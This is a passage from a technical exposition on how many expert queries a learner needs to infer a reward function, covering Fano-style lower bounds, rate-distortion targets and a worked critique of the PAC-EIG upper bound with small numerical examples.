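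Shaping does not change the optimal policy, so it does not harm an apprentice that stays in the same world. It does weaken the case for learning the reward to reuse it elsewhere. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward learned under one set of transition probabilities may give the wrong optimal policies under another, however small the change. They prove the same for a change of discount factor in nearly every world. In the worst case, the learned and true rewards are as far apart in the new setting as the paper's distance measure allows.

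The learner needs different evidence to reduce this ambiguity. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a learner can determine a reward up to a constant from two experts who share it but act in different environments, or with different discount factors, if their situations differ in the right way. A stop query, which lets a person stop the cart, can also help by detecting the depot's bonus. If a person with β = ln 4 watches the cart about to make the good turn at junction 2, the odds that they let it finish rather than stop it are 4 to 1 without the bonus and 4,096 to 1 with it.

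The scale of the reward is a separate problem, because the expert's choices depend only on the product of β and the reward. In the two-action example, a gap of 1 with β = 1 gives the same choice probabilities as a gap of 0.1 with β = 10. If both are unknown, the learner can still find the better action, but it cannot determine whether choosing the worse one would lose more reward than the tolerance ε. Skalse and Abate show that assuming the wrong β only multiplies the learned reward by a positive constant, which does not change the ranking of policies. Their result assumes that the expert's choice probabilities are known exactly. With only a few answers, a wrong β also makes the learner overconfident or underconfident.

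Ghosal and colleagues separate the two by calibration. They ask a person to act on a reward the experimenters chose, so its scale is known, and fit β to the answers. In their experiments, 20 answers of each kind, spread over four such rewards, were enough for a useful estimate. They acknowledge that the method only works if people can adopt a reward on request, which may be difficult outside settings like a driving simulator.

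### Experts with systematic faults

Some experts have flaws that no value of β describes, such as planning only a few steps ahead. Chan and colleagues simulated several such biases in small random worlds with 64 candidate rewards. For all but one bias, they found some strength at which a learner that knew about the bias could, given enough data, infer the reward better than it could from a perfect expert.

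They found the same effect in a simulated driving task with four candidate rewards, or ln 4 ≈ 1.386 nats of uncertainty. A driver who planned three steps ahead gave the learner 0.696 nats, and one who planned seven steps ahead gave 0.004. The three-step driver left the road to overtake when the reward put enough weight on speed, and otherwise merged. The seven-step driver merged under all four rewards. The extra information from the three-step driver is about the reward, and an apprentice needs little of it if it only has to merge well.

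The benefit also depends on modelling the bias. In Chan and colleagues' work, a learner that treated biased experts as Boltzmann-rational sometimes ended up with worse beliefs than its prior. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, need less detail about how an expert errs. Their learner observes an optimal expert and weaker ones, and is given an upper bound ξ on how much value each weaker expert loses. In their simplest example, if the optimal expert takes one action and a weaker expert takes another, the rewards of the two actions can differ by at most ξ. For rewards between 0 and 1 and ξ = 0.1, this leaves 19% of the reward pairs that the optimal expert's choice alone would allow. A weaker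 expert helps only when it acts differently from the optimal one, and helps most when the bound on its loss is small. They also prove that estimating the whole set of compatible rewards is statistically harder with the extra experts than with the optimal expert alone.

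## The fewest queries any method can need

Each expert answer gives a limited amount of information about the reward, and finding a good policy requires a certain amount. Dividing the amount required by the most that one answer can give yields a lower bound on the number of queries any method needs. Naghshvar and Javidi (2013) explain their lower bounds this way in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*. They study a decision maker who chooses measurements one at a time to find out which of several hypotheses is true. A learner that questions an expert has the same problem.

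### The bound for finding the exact policy

Suppose there are M candidate rewards, all equally likely and each with a different optimal policy. The learner must find the right policy with probability at least 1 − δ. Let C be the largest expected information gain from any single query, whatever the learner believes when it asks.

The learner starts with ln M nats of uncertainty. If it always asked exactly n questions, the expected entropy would fall by at most nC. A learner that stops when it is confident asks a random number N, and N depends on the answers. But it decides whether to ask each question before it sees the answer, so every question it does ask lowers the entropy by at most C on average. Adding these up gives

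ln M − (expected entropy at the stop) ≤ C × E[N]

Berlin, Nakiboğlu and colleagues prove this step in *A Simple Converse of Burnashev's Reliability Function* for a receiver who listens to a noisy channel and chooses when to stop. They add C to the posterior entropy for every symbol received. The sum never falls on average, and Doob's optional stopping theorem extends this from fixed times to random ones if E[N] is finite. If E[N] is infinite, the result holds trivially.

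The argument requires the learner to decide when to stop from the answers alone. In the two-action example with β × gap = 1, the expert picks the better action with probability 0.731. If someone who knew the better action stopped the learner at the first correct answer, the learner would need only 1/0.731 ≈ 1.4 queries on average and would never be wrong. This is because the signal to stop would reveal that the last answer was correct, which the learner could not know from the answers alone.

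Fano's inequality supplies the other half of the bound, a limit on how uncertain the learner can still be if its policy is usually right. Suppose that after the last answer someone tells the learner whether its policy is correct. This news is worth at most h(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) nats. If the policy is right, no uncertainty remains, and if it is wrong, at most M − 1 candidates are left. The entropy at the stop is therefore at most h(δ) + δ ln(M − 1), and so

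E[N] ≥ (ln M − h(δ) − δ ln(M − 1)) / C

The bound holds for any δ up to 1 − 1/M, the failure rate of a blind guess. For a non-uniform prior, Naghshvar and Javidi replace ln M with the prior's entropy. Because the bound holds for the prior-averaged standard, it also holds for the Bayesian and worst-case PAC criteria. Theorists can also use the inequality to prove minimax bounds for imitation by choosing a prior that makes the problem hard.

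*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives the simpler form that most papers use, in which the error probability is at least 1 − (I + ln 2)/ln M, where I is the information gained. With only two candidates (M = 2), this bound is never above zero, so the two-action example needs the sharper version.

### What the bound gives in small examples

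In the two-action example, M = 2 and the term δ ln(M − 1) disappears. For δ = 0.05, h(δ) is 0.199 nats, and the most an answer can yield is 0.111 nats, so

E[N] ≥ (0.693 − 0.199) / 0.111 ≈ 4.5

A learner that asks until one action leads by three answers reaches a posterior probability of 0.953 and takes 5.9 queries on average. It gains 0.502 nats of information, or about 0.085 per query. The bound is lower because it counts 0.111 nats for every query, and a query can provide that much only when the two actions are equally likely to be the better one.

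Xing proves two related bounds in work on human comparisons. The first, in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), is a version of Fano's inequality for a learner that chooses its questions as it goes. It bounds the information in each answer by the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities under any two candidates. This divergence is often easier to calculate than C but can be much larger. In the two-action example, it is 0.462 nats, while C is 0.111. The second bound, for two candidates and a fixed number of answers, gives a minimum of 3.5 queries for the same example.

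In both approaches, the number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of β × gap when that product is small. Xing notes that it can be small either because the options are nearly equal in value or because they differ a lot in a way that people rarely notice. Xing reanalyses a perceptual experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their sensitivity to one step of difference, which corresponds to β × gap, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. For a gap of one step and δ = 0.05, the Fano bound is 20 answers for the least sensitive person and 1.1 for the most sensitive.

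With more states, the bound grows with the number of decisions that the prior leaves open. Suppose each of |S| states has |A| actions that are equally likely to be best, and the best action in one state gives no information about the others. There are then |A|^|S| possible policies, with an entropy of |S| ln |A|, and the bound is close to

E[N] ≥ ((1 − δ) |S| ln |A| − h(δ)) / C

Suppose there are ten states with four actions each, and δ = 0.05. If β times the gap between the best action and each of the others is 1, an answer yields at most 0.118 nats and the learner needs at least 110 queries, or 11 per state. With a perfect expert, an answer yields up to ln 4 nats and the bound falls to 9.4 queries in total.

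The two grid worlds of Lopes and colleagues differ in the same way. In one, the goal is an unknown cell among 225, so the uncertainty is ln 225 ≈ 5.4 nats. In the other, each of 100 unrelated cells has four moves that are equally likely to be the best one, so the uncertainty is 100 ln 4 ≈ 139 nats.

### Where the bound falls short

C is the largest gain under any belief, but the learner may rarely hold a belief that allows it. Suppose there are 100 states and 100 equally likely candidates. Under candidate i, a perfect expert turns left in state i and right everywhere else. An answer would yield ln 2 nats if the learner gave one candidate a probability of one half, so C = ln 2 and the bound with δ = 0 is ln 100 / ln 2 ≈ 6.6 queries. But the first question yields only 0.056 nats, and the learner can do no better than check the states one by one, which takes about 50 queries on average. The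 learner needs more queries than the bound because the expert only reports what to do in the state the learner asks about, while the sender in a communication system could encode the candidate's number efficiently.

The bound also stops growing as δ shrinks. In the two-action example it never exceeds 6.2 queries, even though a learner with an imperfect expert can never be completely certain. Berlin and colleagues derive a second bound, from the difficulty of telling two hypotheses apart, that grows in proportion to ln(1/δ). For a failure probability of one in a million, this bound is 25 queries, and a learner that asks until its posterior probability of error is that low needs about 30.

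At moderate error rates, a learner judged on its average error can save queries by giving up early in some runs. *A Tight Second-Order Converse Bound for Variable-Length Feedback Codes* (Yavas, 2026) shows this for long messages sent over a noisy channel. In any sequence of codes that approaches the best possible rate at a fixed error probability, nearly all errors come from cases where the receiver stops after a negligible share of the usual time. Similarly, in the ten-state problem with a perfect expert, a learner can guess without asking anything in 5% of runs and ask about all ten states in the rest, for an average of 9.5 queries. The Bayesian PAC criterion rules this out because it limits the chance of error after every set of answers. A learner that skips one state has a 75% chance of getting that state wrong, so it must ask about all ten.

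Naghshvar and Javidi also consider a decision maker whose loss is the number of samples taken, plus a penalty L if the conclusion is wrong. They prove that if L is below ln M / C and M is large enough, the best plan is to guess without taking any samples. This result depends on treating every wrong conclusion as equally bad. But a policy that is right in nine states out of ten can still be valuable, and a learner may be able to find one with far fewer queries.

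### When near-optimal is enough

The learner usually has a tolerance ε for regret, so several policies may be good enough under the same reward. Let p be the largest prior probability with which any single policy, picked before asking anything, meets the tolerance. To meet it with probability at least 1 − δ, where 1 − δ is more than p, the learner must gather at least

(1 − δ) ln(1/p) + δ ln(1/(1 − p)) − h(δ)

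nats, and dividing by C gives the bound on E[N]. When only one candidate in M suits each policy, p is 1/M and the expression reduces to the numerator of the earlier bound.

This follows from judging the learner's policy against the true reward and then against an unrelated reward drawn from the same prior. The policy is good enough with probability at least 1 − δ under the true reward, but with probability at most p under the unrelated one. The mutual information between reward and policy measures how different these two situations are, so it must be large enough to account for the change in success rate. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) uses this kind of argument to extend Fano's inequality to any prior and any loss that is either 0 or 1. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) states the result for a learner that interacts with its source of data. *Fano's inequality for random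 variables* (2017) also allows quantities anywhere between 0 and 1, which suits graded losses.

Suppose that in the ten-state problem every wrong action loses the same amount of reward, and ε allows at most one mistake. Each policy is then good enough for 31 of the 4¹⁰ candidates: the one it matches exactly and the 30 that differ from it in one state. This lowers the bound from 110 queries to 82.

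If the target is a limit d on expected regret, the learner needs the rate-distortion function from the theory of lossy compression:

R(d) = the smallest I(reward; policy) that allows E[regret] ≤ d

The minimum is over every way of drawing a policy given the reward, including ways that no learner could carry out. The learner computes its policy from the answers, so the policy contains no more information about the reward than the answers do. This gives

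R(d) ≤ I(reward; policy) ≤ I(reward; answers) ≤ C × E[N]

and therefore E[N] ≥ R(d)/C. A PAC target fits the same scheme if the designer counts a regret above ε as 1 and anything less as 0, and limits the average to δ. For M equally likely candidates with distinct policies, R(δ) is exactly the numerator of the Fano bound.

To find R(d), we weight each policy by its overall frequency times exp(−λ × regret), then adjust λ until the expected regret is d. The delivery cart then makes more mistakes at junction 2, where a wrong turn adds 0.9 to the regret, than at junction 1, where it adds 1. With β = ln 4, an answer from the cart's expert gives at most 0.193 nats of information.

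| Target for the cart | Information needed (nats) | Lower bound on queries | Average for a simple plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both turns right with probability 0.9 | 0.951 | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| Turn at junction 1 right with probability 0.9 | 0.368 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Expected regret of 0.38 | 0.385 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Expected regret of 0.112 | 0.938 | 4.9 | 5.9 |

The second target is enough when ε = 0.95, and it cuts the bound by more than half. For an expected regret of 0.38, the learner asks once at each junction and follows the answers, and practically no plan could use fewer queries. For an expected regret of 0.112, the learner asks at each junction until one turn leads by two answers. That takes one query more than the bound, because the later answers yield less than 0.193 nats of information.

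*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) builds a learning method on this trade-off. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the payoffs it receives. Many algorithms seek the best option even when finding it takes far more information than finding a nearly best one. If rewards lose value with time, the extra search may not be worthwhile. Russo and Van Roy's agent instead seeks a satisficing action, a near-optimal option that takes less information to identify. They prove a general bound on the agent's discounted regret and show that its advantage over Thompson sampling, a standard method that aims for the best option, can be arbitrarily large.

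The difference can be infinite. If there are infinitely many options and each one's value is an independent random number between 0 and 1, no finite amount of information identifies the best one. But the position of the first option worth at least 0.95 has an entropy of only h(0.05)/0.05 ≈ 4.0 nats.

A satisficing agent needs a target to learn, and it is hard for a designer to choose one without knowing the environment. *Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) has the agent choose the target itself. The designer sets one number for how heavily lost reward counts against information, and the agent finds the target with the best trade-off under its current beliefs, using the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard way to compute rate-distortion functions. A follow-up, *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021), combines this with a more efficient way of gathering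 the information. *On Bits and Bandits* (Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) studies the trade-off between information and reward differently, and gives lower bounds on Bayesian regret that depend on how much information the agent has accumulated.

These agents learn mainly from payoffs and lose reward while they learn, so their regret bounds do not translate directly into numbers of expert queries. The amount of information needed for a given regret still applies to expert queries, because it depends on the prior and the regret, not on the information's source.

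### A bound for recovering a reward

Komanduru and Honorio (2021) apply Fano's inequality to a different problem in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They ask how much data a learner needs to find a reward function that produces a given optimal policy when it must estimate the transition probabilities from observed trajectories.

Each of their candidates consists of a reward and a world with n states and two actions. The first action leads to every state with equal probability and is optimal in every state of every candidate. The candidates differ in their rewards and in where the second action leads. Komanduru and Honorio construct them by placing well-separated points on a sphere and joining neighbouring points into flat facets, each of which defines one candidate. The reward points towards the facet's centre, and the facet's position determines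 the second action's transition probabilities. Because the facets do not overlap, each reward makes the first action optimal in its own world and in none of the others.

They also require the candidates to meet a separation condition. The absolute values of the reward must add up to 1, and in every state the optimal action must lead to a higher expected next-state value than any other action, by a margin of at least b. (They call this margin β, but it is unrelated to the expert's rationality.) Without this margin, a tiny error in the estimated transitions could change which action is optimal.

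With the margin set near the largest value the construction allows, there are n candidates. To identify the right one more than half the time, the learner needs at least 0.5 ln n − ln 2 nats of information. Each observed transition gives at most about 3.4/n nats, so the number of transitions required grows in proportion to n log n. For 100 states, a learner that sees a trajectory of 47 states or fewer fails at least half the time. For smaller margins, the bound is of order log n / (n²b²), so halving the margin quadruples the bound.

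Komanduru and Honorio tested five existing methods in a simulated world with seven states, seven actions and b ≈ 0.0032, where the formula gives roughly 370 samples. All five succeeded less than half the time with sample counts below or close to the bound, and improved only well above it. These results are consistent with the bound but are little evidence of how tight it is.

This bound applies to the number of observed transitions, not expert queries, although Bajgar and colleagues place it at the start of the theory on query counts. An apprentice facing these candidates would not need to ask anything, because the first action is optimal in all of them. Watching an expert always take that action would not help identify the reward either, since its consequences are the same in every candidate. Only seeing where the second action leads gives any information, and a learner with a complete model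 of its world already knows where it leads. So the n log n bound is consistent with the fact that a perfect expert can reveal an optimal policy in at most n answers.

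## An upper bound from prior entropy and information gain per query

The lower bound relied on the most information that one answer can give. An upper bound divides the learner's initial uncertainty by the least information that one answer gives. This works only if some query yields at least a fixed amount of information whenever the learner's policy is not yet good enough. Bajgar and colleagues prove this for a Boltzmann-rational expert and calculate the amount. Their bound is finite for every prior, but it is far above the number of queries a learner needs in simple examples.

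### From information per query to a query count

Let H₀ be the initial entropy of some unknown quantity with finitely many possible values, and Hₙ its entropy after n answers. The learner stops after N queries, once it has met its standard. Suppose that, whatever the answers so far, each query it makes before stopping lowers the entropy by at least c on average. Then

E[N] ≤ H₀ / c

*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (Kötzing, 2024) illustrates the idea with a lottery winner who has a million dollars and spends an average of 10,000 a day. The money lasts 100 days on average, even if the winner comes home from the casino richer on some days.

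To prove the bound, add c to the entropy for every query made, and call the sum Zₙ. It equals Hₙ + cn until the learner stops, and keeps its last value from then on. With each query, the entropy falls by at least c on average while the other term rises by exactly c, so Z never rises on average. Probability theorists call such a process a supermartingale. The expected value of Zₙ is therefore at most H₀ for every n. Entropy is never negative, so Zₙ is at least c times the number of queries made so far, which is the smaller of n and N. This gives

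c × E[min(n, N)] ≤ E[Zₙ] ≤ H₀

As n grows, the left-hand side approaches c × E[N], which completes the proof. We don't need to assume that the learner stops, because a finite E[N] implies that it does. The lower bound came from a similar sum, with C in place of c.

Researchers who study randomised search algorithms call this result the additive drift theorem. According to *Drift Analysis* (2017), it has been rediscovered many times under various names. In *First-Hitting Times Under Additive Drift*, Kötzing and Krejca (2018) prove it for any process that cannot go below zero and show why the theorem needs that condition. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, and at each step it has a 1% chance of dropping to −99 and otherwise stays at 1. It falls by 1 per step on average, so the formula would predict an average wait of one step before it drops below zero, but the average wait is 100 steps. The entropy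 of a continuous reward can also be negative, so the lemma does not apply to it. Bajgar and colleagues avoid the problem by sorting the possible regrets into a few categories.

The paper's proof of this step treats N as a fixed number. It subtracts c from the expected entropy N times, then solves for N using the fact that the result cannot be negative. But N varies from run to run, and some runs have already stopped when others make their next query. The same argument would also cap the length of every run, which is false. In the two-action example with β × gap = 1, a learner that asks until one action leads by three answers gains at least 0.0477 nats per query on average before it stops. The initial entropy is 0.693 nats, so the argument would imply that no run lasts longer than 14.5 queries, but about 4% of runs take 15 or more. The theorem bounds the expected number of queries, and the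 supermartingale argument proves that bound.

### The quantity the learner asks about

The lemma leaves open which unknown quantity the entropy refers to. Bajgar and colleagues base theirs on immediate regret, the value lost by taking the apprentice's action in one state and acting optimally afterwards. They compare the apprentice's action π(s) with each alternative a in the same state:

R*(s, a) = the larger of 0 and Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π(s))

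Each comparison then has one of three statuses:

| Status of π(s) relative to a | Condition |
|---|---|
| Correct | R*(s, a) = 0 |
| Approximately correct | 0 < R*(s, a) < (1 − γ)ε |
| Not correct | R*(s, a) ≥ (1 − γ)ε |

With ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.05. Suppose a state has three actions with Q* values of 5, 4.97 and 4. If the apprentice takes the second, its choice is approximately correct relative to the first and correct relative to the third. If it takes the third, its choice is not correct relative to either of the others. The learner doesn't know the true Q* values, so each status has a posterior distribution.

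PAC-EIG ranks possible queries by their expected information gain about all the statuses of the current apprentice policy. Bajgar and colleagues first considered information about the policy's total regret, but rejected it because the regret can be certain even when the best action is unknown. Suppose one action returns 0 and two others return +50 and −100, but the learner does not know which returns which. An apprentice that maximises expected return takes the safe action, because the other two average −25. Its regret is certain to be 50, so no answer can give any information about the regret, even though an answer could help the learner find the action worth 50. Comparing the safe action with each alternative separately solves this, because either alternative might be 50 better or 100 worse.

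The proof uses the middle status to ensure that "correct" and "not correct" always differ in value by at least (1 − γ)ε, a difference that shows up in the expert's choices. With only two categories, acceptable and unacceptable, the immediate regret could be just below the threshold under some rewards and just above it under the others. The expert would then behave almost identically in both cases, so an answer would hardly help to tell them apart.

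### The least that the best query yields

The first step of the proof traces a large total regret to a large error in a single state. For any state s, the Bellman equations give

V*(s) − V^π(s) = [V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s))] + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) [V*(s′) − V^π(s′)], summed over next states s′

The first bracket is the immediate regret in s. Let Δ be the largest immediate regret in any state, and G the largest total regret from any starting state. Then G ≤ Δ + γG, so G ≤ Δ/(1 − γ). This bound is the total regret of an agent whose immediate regret is Δ at every step forever. A policy with total regret R therefore has an immediate regret of at least (1 − γ)R in some state, which explains the threshold in the table.

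Suppose the apprentice policy fails the PAC criterion, so its regret is at least ε with posterior probability greater than δ. Under each reward that makes the regret this large, at least one state has a serious error, meaning an immediate regret of at least (1 − γ)ε. The state may differ from one reward to the next, but there are only |S| states, so at least one of them has a serious error with posterior probability at least δ/|S|. With ten states and δ = 0.05, this lower bound is 0.005.

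The learner can gain information by asking about this state. Bajgar and colleagues assume that the apprentice takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state, so its action is optimal with probability at least 1/|A|. If the apprentice's action is a serious error, one of the other |A| − 1 actions is optimal. If a′ is the one most likely to be optimal in that case, then a′ beats the apprentice's action by at least (1 − γ)ε with probability at least δ/(|S|(|A| − 1)).

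If the apprentice's action is optimal, the expert picks it at least as often as a′. If a′ is better by (1 − γ)ε or more, the expert picks the apprentice's action at most e^(−β(1−γ)ε) times as often as a′. In the second case, the expert picks a′ with probability at least 1/(|A|(|A| − 1)), because a′ is optimal with probability at least 1/(|A| − 1), and a Boltzmann-rational expert takes an optimal action with probability at least 1/|A|.

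To measure how far apart the two patterns of behaviour are, the proof uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each action. The figures above make this distance at least

d = (1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε)) / (2|A|(|A| − 1))

Pinsker's inequality turns this into information. It states that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions, in nats, is at least twice the square of their total variation distance. The mutual information between the answer and the status is an average of divergences, each measured from the expert's behaviour under one status to the expert's overall behaviour as the learner predicts it. The overall behaviour cannot be close to both patterns at once, and the two divergences add up to at least d². Each counts in proportion to the probability of its case, which is at least δ/(|S|(|A| − 1)) for both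 when δ is no more than 1/2. Multiplying this by d² gives the minimum gain:

c = δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|)

Other choices of apprentice policy may not guarantee a minimum information gain per query. Suppose the agent acts once, and one action gives 0 while the other gives 1 with probability 0.999 and −10,000 otherwise. The policy with the lowest expected regret takes the first action. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, it fails the PAC criterion because its regret is 1 with probability 0.999. But the learner is already almost certain that this policy isn't within ε of optimal. The remaining uncertainty has an entropy of 0.008 nats, so no answer can yield more information than that about it. Making the large loss rarer and larger would push this limit toward zero. The policy most likely to be correct takes the second action and meets the criterion without any queries. A designer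 who worries about the loss of 10,000 needs a smaller δ or a different criterion.

The theorem assumes that no policy meets the criterion, but the proof only uses the failure of the policy most likely to be correct. The bound therefore applies to the number of queries until that policy meets the criterion. Bajgar and colleagues add that the argument can be adapted to other policies that are likely enough to have low regret in each state. They expect the policy with the lowest expected regret to be one of these in practice.

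### The resulting bound

For a single apprentice policy there are |S|(|A| − 1) statuses with three possible values each, so their joint entropy is at most ln 3 · |S|(|A| − 1). But the lemma requires one quantity that stays the same throughout, and the statuses change when answers change the apprentice policy. Suppose the apprentice takes action a because it is almost certainly better than both b and c, while the learner has no idea which of b and c is better. The statuses of a have almost no entropy. If some unlikely answers then show that a is bad and the apprentice switches to b, the comparison between b and c starts to matter, and the entropy rises.

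Bajgar and colleagues therefore count the statuses of all possible apprentice policies together. There are |A|^|S| policies, but a status in one state depends only on the apprentice's action there, so there are only |S||A|(|A| − 1) statuses, with a joint entropy of at most

ln 3 · |S||A|(|A| − 1)

A query that gives c nats of information about the current policy's statuses gives at least as much about this larger collection. Dividing the entropy limit by the minimum gain yields the theorem:

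E[N] ≤ 4 ln 3 · |S|²|A|³(|A| − 1)⁴ / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²)

This holds for any prior. If the designer knows that the statuses have lower entropy under the prior, they can use that entropy instead of the general limit. The bound also holds when the expert answers with whole trajectories, because a trajectory includes the action in the starting state. Bajgar and colleagues do not derive a better bound for trajectories, since without further assumptions a trajectory might end after one step.

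In the two-action example, suppose the agent faces the same choice at every step, so the wrong action loses gap/(1 − γ) in total. If ε is just below this loss, β(1 − γ)ε is almost exactly 1. For δ = 0.05, the entropy limit is 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.20 nats, the minimum gain is 0.00125 nats, and the upper bound is about 1,760 queries. The lower bound for this example was 4.5 queries, and the learner that asks until one action leads by three answers takes 5.9 on average. The next table shows how the upper bound changes with each quantity.

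| States | Actions | β(1 − γ)ε | δ | Upper bound on expected queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 1,760 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.005 | 17,600 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 77,600 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 176,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.14 million |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 114 million |
| 10 | 4 | perfect expert | 0.05 | 45.6 million |

The bound is proportional to 1/δ because a serious error may be as unlikely as δ/|S|, and checking for something so unlikely gives the learner little information. In the two-action example with a failure probability of one in a million, the bound is 88 million queries, but about 30 are enough. The bound is also proportional to |S|², with one factor of |S| coming from the entropy and the other from spreading the probability of a serious error over all the states. It grows as |A|⁷ when |A| is large, so doubling the number of actions multiplies it by at least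 128.

Bajgar and colleagues say only that the bound depends inversely on ε. When β(1 − γ)ε is small, 1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε) is close to β(1 − γ)ε, so the bound grows as 1/ε², 1/β² and 1/(1 − γ)². Reducing β(1 − γ)ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by 91. The inverse-square rate is right when actions differ in value by about the threshold, because the lower bound grows with the inverse square of β × gap. When β(1 − γ)ε is large, 1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε) approaches 1 and the bound stops falling.

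With a perfect expert, the bound still grows as |S|²/δ, although |S| queries are enough.

The lemma also covers a learner that asks about states at random. This learner has a 1/|S| chance of picking the state that the proof identifies, and the average gain from its other queries is never negative. Its average gain is therefore at least c/|S|, which makes its upper bound on the number of queries |S| times as large. The theorem guarantees that choosing queries by PAC-EIG works, but we can learn little about how many queries it saves by comparing two loose upper bounds.

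Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that their bound is tight. They consider it more important that learning continues until the policy meets the criterion. With some earlier methods for choosing queries, the learner can keep querying an uninformative state forever.

### Where the slack lies

The next table divides the gap between 1,760 and 5.9 in the two-action example among the steps of the proof. Each row keeps the changes above it and replaces one more estimate with its actual value. The rows for the minimum gain use the values at a lead of two answers, where the learner gains least before it stops.

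| Change to the calculation | Bound on expected queries |
|---|---|
| Published formula | 1,760 |
| Actual initial entropy | 555 |
| Actual distance between the expert's two patterns of behaviour | 65 |
| Actual divergences instead of Pinsker's inequality | 39 |
| Actual probabilities of the two cases | 14.5 |
| Gain averaged over unfinished runs | 9.6 |
| Entropy left at the stop subtracted | 6.9 |
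| Exact average | 5.9 |

The entropy limit of 2 ln 3 allows for two statuses with three values each, but there are only two candidates here, so the initial entropy is ln 2. The largest loss comes from the distance between the two patterns of behaviour, which is 0.462, while the proof guarantees only 0.158. The proof does not use the fact that the expert favours the apprentice's action when it is optimal, and it takes the probability of choosing a better a′ to be 0.5 when it is 0.731. The minimum gain depends on the square of the distance, so the smaller distance reduces it by a factor of 8.6. Pinsker's inequality and the step that combines the two divergences reduce it by a factor of only 1.7. The proof also uses a probability of 0.05 for both cases, although at a lead of two the apprentice's action is right with probability 0.881 and wrong with probability 0.119.

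The next two improvements concern the lemma. Kötzing proves that the gain only has to average at least c at each step over the runs that have not yet stopped, rather than reach c after every possible set of answers. In the example, some unfinished runs are at a lead of two while others are back at zero, where the next answer gives more information. The average gain never falls below 0.0725 nats, which reduces the bound to 9.6. The learner also always stops with 0.191 nats of entropy left, so the queries only have to remove the other 0.502 nats.

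With several states, the formula combines a large initial uncertainty with a small gain per query that can occur only near the end of learning. In the example with ten states, four actions and a perfect expert, the minimum gain is calculated for a probability of serious error of only 0.005 in the worst state. If the learner is already 99.5% sure of the best action in every state, its total uncertainty about the best actions is at most 0.37 nats. A perfect answer identifies the best action in one state and yields up to 0.037 nats, so ten answers are enough. The formula instead divides an entropy of 132 nats by a gain of about 0.000003.

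Kötzing shows the same kind of waste in the coupon collector problem. A collector gets one random coupon a day, out of n kinds, and wants at least one of each. Progress is slowest when only one kind is missing, because the daily chance of finding it is 1/n. Assuming this chance throughout gives a bound of n² days, or 10,000 for n = 100. Using the actual chance of finding a new kind, which is proportional to the number still missing, gives a bound of n(1 + ln n), or about 561 days. A similar change to the analysis of expert queries can replace the factor 1/δ with a logarithm.

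The threshold (1 − γ)ε assumes that the agent could repeat its worst error forever, but the delivery cart makes only two decisions. For ε = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and β = ln 4, the formula gives a bound of about 314,000 queries, while a simple plan takes 7.8 on average. Bajgar and colleagues note that a limited number of steps allows a higher threshold. The cart's errors carry a total weight of at most 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, not 10, so the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.26 and the bound falls to about 15,000. Every wrong turn has an immediate regret of 1, and using this figure in place of the threshold lowers the bound to 2,500.

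They also suggest replacing |S| with the number of states the agent can reach within 1/(1 − γ) steps. This is only approximately valid, because errors in states further away can still add a good deal to the regret. With γ = 0.9, for example, the steps after the tenth carry about 35% of the total weight. Leaving out states that the agent can never reach is safe.

**The number of actions.** Most of the growth in |A| is avoidable. The proof compares the apprentice's action with each alternative, and then has to count these comparisons for every action the apprentice might take. In the version of the paper in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, Bajgar and colleagues define the statuses differently in the appendix, comparing each action with the best one in its state. These statuses do not depend on the apprentice policy, and there are only |S||A| of them. The resulting bound is

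8 ln 2 · |S|²|A|⁴ / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²)

It gives about 4,440 queries for the two-action example, more than the newer formula, but it is smaller whenever there are three or more actions. The factor ln 2 is a mistake, because it allows each status only two values, and the proof needs to distinguish "correct" from "approximately correct". With ln 3 in its place, and with the two divergences combined as in the newer proof, the bound becomes

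4 ln 3 · |S|²|A|³(|A| − 1) / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²)

The older formula applies to a learner that ranks queries by how much information they give about these statuses. It still gives 1,760 for two actions, but for four actions its value is 27 times smaller than the newer formula's, and for large |A| it grows as |A|⁴ instead of |A|⁷.

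## Bounds that grow only with the logarithm of the error probability

The 1/δ bound uses the smallest information gain for every query, although gains are that small only near the end. In the two-action example with β × gap = 1 and a failure probability of one in a million, the learner stops once one action leads by 14 answers. At a lead of 13, the next answer yields about 0.000001 nats of information. At that rate, removing the initial 0.693 nats of uncertainty would take about 660,000 queries. But only about 0.00003 nats remain at a lead of 13, and the whole run takes about 30 queries on average.

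### Counting in log-odds

A better measure of progress is the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that x is the better action. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 0.731/0.269 = e when the expert picks x, and divides them by e when the expert picks y. Each answer therefore moves the log-odds up or down by 1, however confident the learner already is.

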